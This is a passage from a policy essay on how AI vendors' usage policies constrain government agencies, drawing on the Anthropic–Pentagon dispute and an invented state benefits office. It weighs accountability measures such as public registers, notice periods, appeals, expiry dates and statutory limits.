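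Gantt replies that an illusion of protection is more dangerous than an obvious lack of it. He argues that if the Pentagon had quietly accepted Anthropic's limits, no legislator would have held a hearing and voters would have learned less about the administration's plans. He cites the Church Committee, the Senate investigation that exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI in the 1970s. Public anger led Congress to pass the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978, and Congress amended it in 2008 after more surveillance was exposed.

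The history is less favourable to Gantt than he suggests. The Church Committee also found that three telegraph companies had been giving copies of international telegrams to American intelligence agencies since 1945. If one of them had refused publicly, the scandal and some protection for Americans might have come decades earlier. The 2008 amendments gave legal immunity to phone companies that had helped with warrantless surveillance, so exposure did not simply lead to stronger protection.

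Some experimental evidence suggests that private limits can reduce demand for public ones. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek tougher regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. In the economic model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative expense but leads to delays.

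These studies cover companies that restrain themselves, so their findings may not apply to a company that restrains a government customer. If they do, Anthropic's limits alone would have done little to reduce the demand for a law. For about two years the limits attracted little public attention, as Gantt would expect. Then Anthropic refused to drop them. The dispute evidently did not stop senators from writing rules on the same subject within months, though it may not have caused them to do so.

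The stopgap argument has a more basic problem. If only one vendor forbids a use, the government can buy from another, and the public gets little protection. If every vendor forbids it, the public is better protected, but a few companies have made a rule that the state can hardly avoid. The experiments suggest that people would also stop asking for a statute in this second case.

### When refusing becomes governing

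A vendor's refusal is merely a decision not to supply if the agency can do the work another way. It comes closer to governing the more it determines whether the agency can do the work at all. Gantt and Rozenshtein disagree about which Anthropic was doing. Gantt says the company determined what the military may do with AI. Rozenshtein says its stance "can't actually constrain the government," because the Pentagon will get what it wants from someone else. The answer depends on how many suppliers there are, whether their terms differ, and how hard it is to switch.

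The Pentagon had several suppliers. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that in July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes. Hegseth reminded Anthropic that he could buy elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with his later claim that the company was trying to seize a veto over military operations. But a supplier with a much better product can have power even when it has competitors. In April 2026, weeks after Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, news reports cited by the District Court said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying the company's new model, Mythos.

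The Pentagon has found it harder to switch from Claude than to find another seller. Its 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed around the beginning of September. In late October, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement. According to media reports, it was using OpenAI's models more but still had trouble removing Claude from critical systems.

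Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?*, explain part of why a complete ban on Claude would be hard to carry out. Claude runs inside products that agencies already use, including Palantir's platforms, Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's Bedrock. Programmers also write software with Claude Code, and nobody can readily identify that software afterwards. This gives Anthropic little power over the agency, however, because finished software generally keeps running after the programmer's Claude account closes.

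The military had a real choice of terms, because other developers accepted "any lawful use" when Anthropic would not. The leading vendors all require human review of some important decisions, so a county benefits office has less choice.

Anthropic therefore probably came closest to controlling what the Pentagon could do with AI while Claude was the only leading model on some classified systems, and its power shrank as rivals arrived. The rules that leading vendors share may have a more lasting effect on small agencies, which cannot negotiate and seldom make the news. Those rules are also among the easiest to defend by their results. Few benefit claimants, for example, would object to a rule that a person must check their file before their payments are stopped.

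### Dependence on vendors

Goodwin and Salem, who work on administrative law, see a larger problem than whose terms should prevail. Even if Anthropic had accepted "any lawful use," the Pentagon would still have relied on a private company's model for important work, and officials would still have decided how to use it through purchasing and configuration rather than through rules open to public comment. Goodwin and Salem also worry about agencies replacing career civil servants with a model, because civil servants run the rulemaking process, can warn Congress about abuses, and might object to an unlawful order.

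Their concern is procedural and applies to both sides of the Anthropic dispute. Biddle's documents show that all four agreements contain an "information sharing" provision under which data flows both ways, and that the companies are expected to influence how the military uses their technology. A vendor can therefore shape an agency's decisions through its engineers' advice even if its usage policy forbids nothing.

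In the short term, Goodwin and Salem want Congress either to bar contractors from supplying AI capable of mass surveillance or autonomous warfare, or to make the Pentagon certify that it does not use AI for those purposes. They cite a 2018 law that restricted purchases from certain Chinese companies and that agencies implemented through rulemaking. Certification seems more workable than a ban on capabilities, because a model that can summarize foreign intelligence can also summarize Americans' private records.

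Their longer-term remedy is for civil servants to design and build the government's own AI tools. Toh and Mullins more modestly propose that the state rebuild its own expertise and take charge of key infrastructure, especially data systems, while still buying some commercial technology. They note that taxpayers funded the development of the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to select targets, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the government. Under their proposal, the government could change models more easily without giving up the best ones, although they admit it would cost more at first.

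Abiri's *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* focuses on participation. Abiri credits Anthropic with explaining Claude's values in detail, but argues that publishing a document does not make a company accountable to the people it affects. In 2023 Anthropic helped run an experiment in which about a thousand Americans, chosen to be representative, contributed principles for a model. Their list overlapped roughly 50% with Anthropic's own and put more weight on impartiality and accessibility. A model trained on it showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks.

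The experiment shows that public participation can change a model's principles without making the model worse. It doesn't show that the public would reject the company's other principles, since a principle may be missing from a list because nobody thought of it. A thousand volunteers also have no authority to decide what the police or the army may do. Abiri recognizes that the right institution does not exist yet and calls Anthropic's constitution a "placeholder" for it.

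Public ownership would not settle what the state may do with AI either. A government that built its own model would no longer need a company's consent, but it would also lose an outsider that could refuse and say why. The president's appointees could choose the model's limits and change them without telling anyone. They could use the model to track every phone in the country unless Congress had outlawed it.

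## What would make such policies accountable

A legislature can outlaw some government uses of AI, but it won't write a rule for every office that buys a model. Vendors' rules will therefore continue to bind agencies, and the people affected need a way to find out about those rules, object to them and get an answer.

### A benefits office on ordinary terms

In an invented example, a state benefits office handles 40,000 claims a month. An AI model summarizes some files for caseworkers and decides eligibility in others. The vendor gives 30 days' notice that it will ban automated eligibility findings, except where the model only applies a fixed formula. When the ban starts, the model refuses to process 12% of claims, or 4,800 a month.

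The vendor emails its notice to the account's administrator, perhaps a technician in the state's IT department, or to the prime contractor if there is one. The technician may not know which claims the ban covers, and the office can't test a version it hasn't received. Caseworkers find out on the 31st day, when files start piling up. Claimants see only that their claims are pending. A legislator might hear about it weeks later from constituents who can't pay their rent.

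Suppose a caseworker needs 45 minutes to decide a claim by hand and has 120 hours a month for such work. The refused claims would take 3,600 hours a month, the work of 30 caseworkers. If the office can spare only ten, they clear 1,600 claims a month and the backlog grows by 3,200. After three months, 9,600 claims are waiting. Many come from people whose circumstances call for judgment, such as the self-employed or separated parents who share custody, because claims that a formula can decide still go through.

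The office can write to the vendor's support staff. An appeals form like Anthropic's would not help, because it is for banned accounts and the vendor has not banned the office. Claimants have no contract with the vendor, which probably owes them nothing, so they can only complain to the office. The office can truthfully blame the vendor's new rule, and the vendor can reply, also truthfully, that it gave the notice it promised.

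The ban may still be a good rule, since a model can wrongly deny aid. But nobody accountable to the claimants decided that avoiding such errors justified the delay.

### Marking a usage policy as a standard

One way to measure what a usage policy lacks is to score it against the five attributes that OMB's Circular A-119 expects of a consensus standards body. The table gives scores for the Anthropic policy that took effect in November 2026, with 2 for each attribute it meets, 1 for each it partly meets and 0 for each it doesn't meet.

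| Attribute | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1 | Anyone can read the policy, and Anthropic uses feedback from some customers, but claimants and other outsiders have no established way to take part |
| Balance | 0 | Anthropic alone decides the content; agencies and claimants have no seat |
| Due process | 0 | Anthropic announced a finished text five weeks ahead, not a draft for comment, and doesn't publish objections or its replies |
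| Appeals | 0 | Users can appeal a ban, but not the wording of a rule or how Anthropic adopted it |
| Consensus | 0 | Anthropic can adopt a rule that most of its customers oppose |

One mark out of ten is a harsh score for a company that never claimed to be a standards body. A high mark wouldn't guarantee good rules either, as the steel companies showed when they packed the vote on plastic conduit. Anthropic could improve two of its zero scores with little effort by publishing drafts and answering procedural complaints. To meet the criteria for balance and consensus, it would have to share control of its own product, which it has good reason to refuse. Most of the accountability will therefore have to come from the agencies that accept the policy.

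### What an agency owes the public

In *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State*, a concept paper from Georgetown University, Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026) argue that an agency must explain its work well enough for the public, not only Congress or the White House, to judge whether it is doing its job. Officials who depart significantly from their public duties must face specified consequences. Cohen and colleagues also think agencies lose legitimacy when procedure paralyses them, so a safeguard that delays every claim would not meet their standard. They exclude law enforcement and border control from their proposals, so the paper is a better guide for a benefits office than for the police.

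Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argued in a 2019 article, *Procurement as Policy*, that agencies buy machine learning systems through ordinary purchasing even though the design of those systems settles policy questions. They wanted agencies to treat such choices as policymaking, giving reasons and involving the public, and to buy systems that officials can question and adjust. Their argument applies well to the vendor's ban on eligibility findings, which changes who decides a claim but reaches the state as a software update.

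### Limits set by statute

A statute binds the agency no matter which model it buys. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced on June 2, covers both subjects on which Anthropic refused to yield. It would bar the Defense Department from using AI to track Americans inside the United States, map their associates, give them risk scores or build dossiers on them. It makes exceptions for cybersecurity, for specific and credible threats to the department, and for people who consent. The bill would also ban autonomous weapons except for a few kinds, such as supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming attacks. The department could field any other autonomous weapon only if Congress passed a resolution naming it.

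The bill's main weakness is that it covers only one department, so the FBI could still run the analysis that the Pentagon could not. Another provision would bar the department from using AI on purchased data for the "primary purpose" of getting around legal protections, but an official who also had a second purpose could probably satisfy it.

Limits are more likely to pass as part of the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress treats as essential. According to the Arms Control Association, the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment," a way for operators to intervene, and records of how systems select targets. It would also ban AI from the decision to launch a nuclear weapon but, unlike Gillibrand's bill, not from choosing nuclear targets. It is less specific about domestic surveillance than the bills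 from individual Democratic senators. The House version mostly directs the department to update its own policy within a year, including procedures for identifying the commanders responsible, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026).

The House passed its defense bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22 (Stassis, 2026, *House passes $1.15 trillion defense bill in near party-line vote*). Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to get the votes to begin debate (LegiScan, 2026, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the committee's text. On October 22, the Center for American Progress was still asking Congress to include strong limits, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Any bill that hasn't become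 law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

None of these measures would help the benefits office. Its state legislature would have to act, and it could settle the main question by deciding which findings a machine may make. The drawback is rigidity, since a rule written for this year's models may work badly for next year's.

### Adopting a vendor's terms in public

An agency could adopt a usage policy much as OSHA adopts a private helmet standard. It would choose a dated edition, publish the rules that affect the public, explain why it accepts them and name the official responsible. This would apply Mulligan and Bamberger's argument directly. Full rulemaking takes many months, which is too long for software that an office may soon replace. A short published decision seems more practical, provided it covers only rules that change how the agency treats people, and not rules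 that need no explanation, such as a ban on malware.

An office that can't manage without a model will accept almost any rule and justify it afterwards, which weakens this safeguard, but voters would at least know whom to blame.

A public register would list the models each agency uses, the version of the policy it accepted, and any exceptions the vendor granted. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers of their algorithms in 2020, and American federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, though these were not designed to record special contract terms. Cohen and colleagues propose a government information commission that would release facts about agencies' operations without waiting for a request. They would also narrow the trade secrets exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, which shields technical details of the tools agencies buy.

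A register would cost little, since the agency already has the contract. It would help small buyers most, because a county health department could see that the CDC had obtained an exception and ask for the same one. A vendor might therefore grant fewer exceptions.

Advance notice of a policy change gives an office time to prepare, and a comment period lets claimants' advocates point out problems. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would make the Defense Department publish any revision of its AI ethics principles 30 days before it took effect. That provision covers only the department's own documents and doesn't require it to take comments. A state could ask for more in its contract, such as 120 days' notice of any new restriction on benefits work, with the old version of the model still running in the meantime.

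The contract would need an exception for emergencies. A vendor that discovers its model helps people make a pathogen should close the gap that day, though it could also misuse the exception to rush through ordinary changes. Companies can also flood an open comment process with friendly submissions. Congress may make special terms harder to impose on military vendors. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) lists a House provision that would limit which standard contract clauses apply to commercial products.

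### Appeals against refusals

When a model refuses to process a claim, the office needs an answer within days. The contract could require the vendor to reply within, say, two working days and to name someone with authority to loosen a filter. If the office and the vendor disagreed about what the policy means, an outside arbitrator could decide. The vendor would have to pay for staff who understand government work. The arbitrator could interpret a bad rule but not replace it.

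Claimants would appeal to the office, not the vendor. Cohen and colleagues propose pooling most appeals against automated decisions, because errors that look random in single files often form a pattern across thousands. Once the agency found the cause, it would correct every affected case, including those of people who never complained. Trained staff would explain the process to claimants and flag troubling cases. Pooling would help a claimant with a unique problem less, so the office would still need to hear some appeals individually.

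Cohen and colleagues are also sceptical of the "human in the loop," since a reviewer may defer to the machine. They would rather have experts decide a sample of cases without seeing the AI's recommendation. Their criticism applies to the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all rely on human review to protect people from bad automated decisions. A caseworker who approves 60 recommendations in a morning may satisfy a usage policy without catching many mistakes.

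### A reviewer for classified uses

Public registers and comment periods cannot cover classified work, but a reviewer with a security clearance could. In Britain, for example, a judicial commissioner must approve many surveillance warrants after a minister has signed them. For the United States, Cohen and colleagues propose an Office of Government Integrity that would monitor how agencies use technology and data. It could look at systems but not change them, and it would have no direct access to citizens' personal data. It would report to the White House and Congress and, in the worst cases, immediately to the public.

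Such an office could have checked whether the Pentagon was respecting Anthropic's two limits, something the company could not check itself. But it could not have stopped a violation, because its main power would be publicity. It would also need protection from the president. Cohen and colleagues note that the current administration dismissed most of the inspectors general who did similar work inside agencies.

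Gillibrand's bill would instead require a Pentagon official at least as senior as an under secretary to approve each high-risk military application in writing. The department would normally have to give Congress 15 days' notice before first deploying that kind of application. This would be cheaper than a new agency but less independent. For example, Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon against Anthropic's limits, was senior enough to give that approval.

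### Expiry dates

An expiry date makes somebody review a rule. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress let detailed rules on autonomous weapons lapse after one or two years unless it renews them. Under Gillibrand's bill, permission for a specific weapon would last three years. A benefits office could likewise set a two-year limit on its acceptance of a vendor's policy and on each exception.

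Renewal takes staff time and can become routine. Congress has repeatedly renewed section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the basis for a large and disputed surveillance programme, sometimes adding protections. When an exception expires, the stricter rule returns, but the expiry of a legal limit may leave people with no protection.

### Changing supplier

Wei and Shu propose testing a military system by asking whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification. To pass, an armed force would convert every model's output to a common format, so that its other software didn't depend on one vendor. It would also control when it moved to a new version and keep the right to return to the old one. To have the same control over a model on a vendor's servers, the benefits office would need a contract requiring the vendor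 to keep the old version running.

The federal government already wants more than one supplier. According to Basumallik and colleagues, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, told defense and intelligence agencies to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt advanced models from several vendors. The previous year's defense act ordered the drafting of model contract terms for intelligence agencies that would reduce their dependence on proprietary information and encourage competition. But WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) notes that the agencies don't have to use these terms, and Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* doubts that agencies will push hard for optional terms. Cohen and colleagues propose letting agencies require vendors' systems to work together and ending the legal preference for private suppliers.

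A second supplier costs money and helps little if every leading vendor has the same rule. Easy switching also frees the agency from both good and bad limits. If the benefits office moved its claims to a vendor that allowed automated refusals, the backlog would disappear, but some claimants might lose aid because of errors that a caseworker would have caught.

### The same office with safeguards

The invented office now has a contract that requires 120 days' notice, early access to the new version and a two-day appeal. The vendor announces its ban to the office, and the announcement appears in the state's public register the same day. The office runs the new version on last month's 40,000 claims, and it refuses 4,800 of them.

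Staff sort the refusals and find 1,600 mistakes, cases where the office had asked only for a summary. They send these to the vendor as one appeal, and the vendor corrects the fault before the ban starts. The vendor does mean to exclude the other 3,200 claims. Legal aid groups comment that many of these claims come from self-employed people. Some groups support the ban anyway, because they don't trust a model to judge irregular income.

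The office's director accepts the ban for two years instead of sending the 3,200 claims to a second vendor, and she publishes her reasons. Deciding the claims by hand takes 2,400 hours a month, which is the work of 20 caseworkers. The office has ten to spare and uses the notice period to hire and train ten more. If each new caseworker costs $80,000 a year, the hiring adds about $21 to the cost of each of these claims.

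Claimants get a letter that says a person will decide their claim and gives a deadline and a telephone number. If the model starts refusing files again, the staff who answer that number can flag the pattern. Claimants who dislike the arrangement can complain to their legislators, who control the director's budget, about her decision. An official chose to accept the vendor's rule and must answer for the result.

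The safeguards don't guarantee this outcome. The legislature might refuse to pay for ten caseworkers, or the vendor might declare an emergency and skip the notice period. The backlog would then return, though the office would know why and could tell claimants.

### Would vendors leave or drop their limits?

Vendors could reasonably object that separate comment periods in fifty states would make government work unprofitable. Smaller companies would probably leave first, reducing the choice of suppliers that agencies need. The procedures might also discourage vendors from setting limits at all, because every restriction would require hearings and published reasons, while a clause allowing "any lawful use" would require neither. Other developers accepted that clause from the Pentagon, so this is a realistic danger.

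States can reduce the danger by giving most of the work to the agency. The vendor would have to give notice, keep an old version running for a few months and answer appeals. The agency would publish the reasons and take comments, and several states could share one review of the same policy. Agencies should also have to explain why they accept a model with no limits on a sensitive use. The vendor would then avoid no paperwork by dropping a restriction, and the public would hear about the choice either way.

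Where the stakes are highest, as with domestic surveillance, a statute can set a limit that doesn't depend on the vendor. For a benefits office, longer notice, a quick appeal and a tested fallback would probably do more good than a long public proceeding. A county too small to negotiate those terms could buy through a contract its state has already negotiated.
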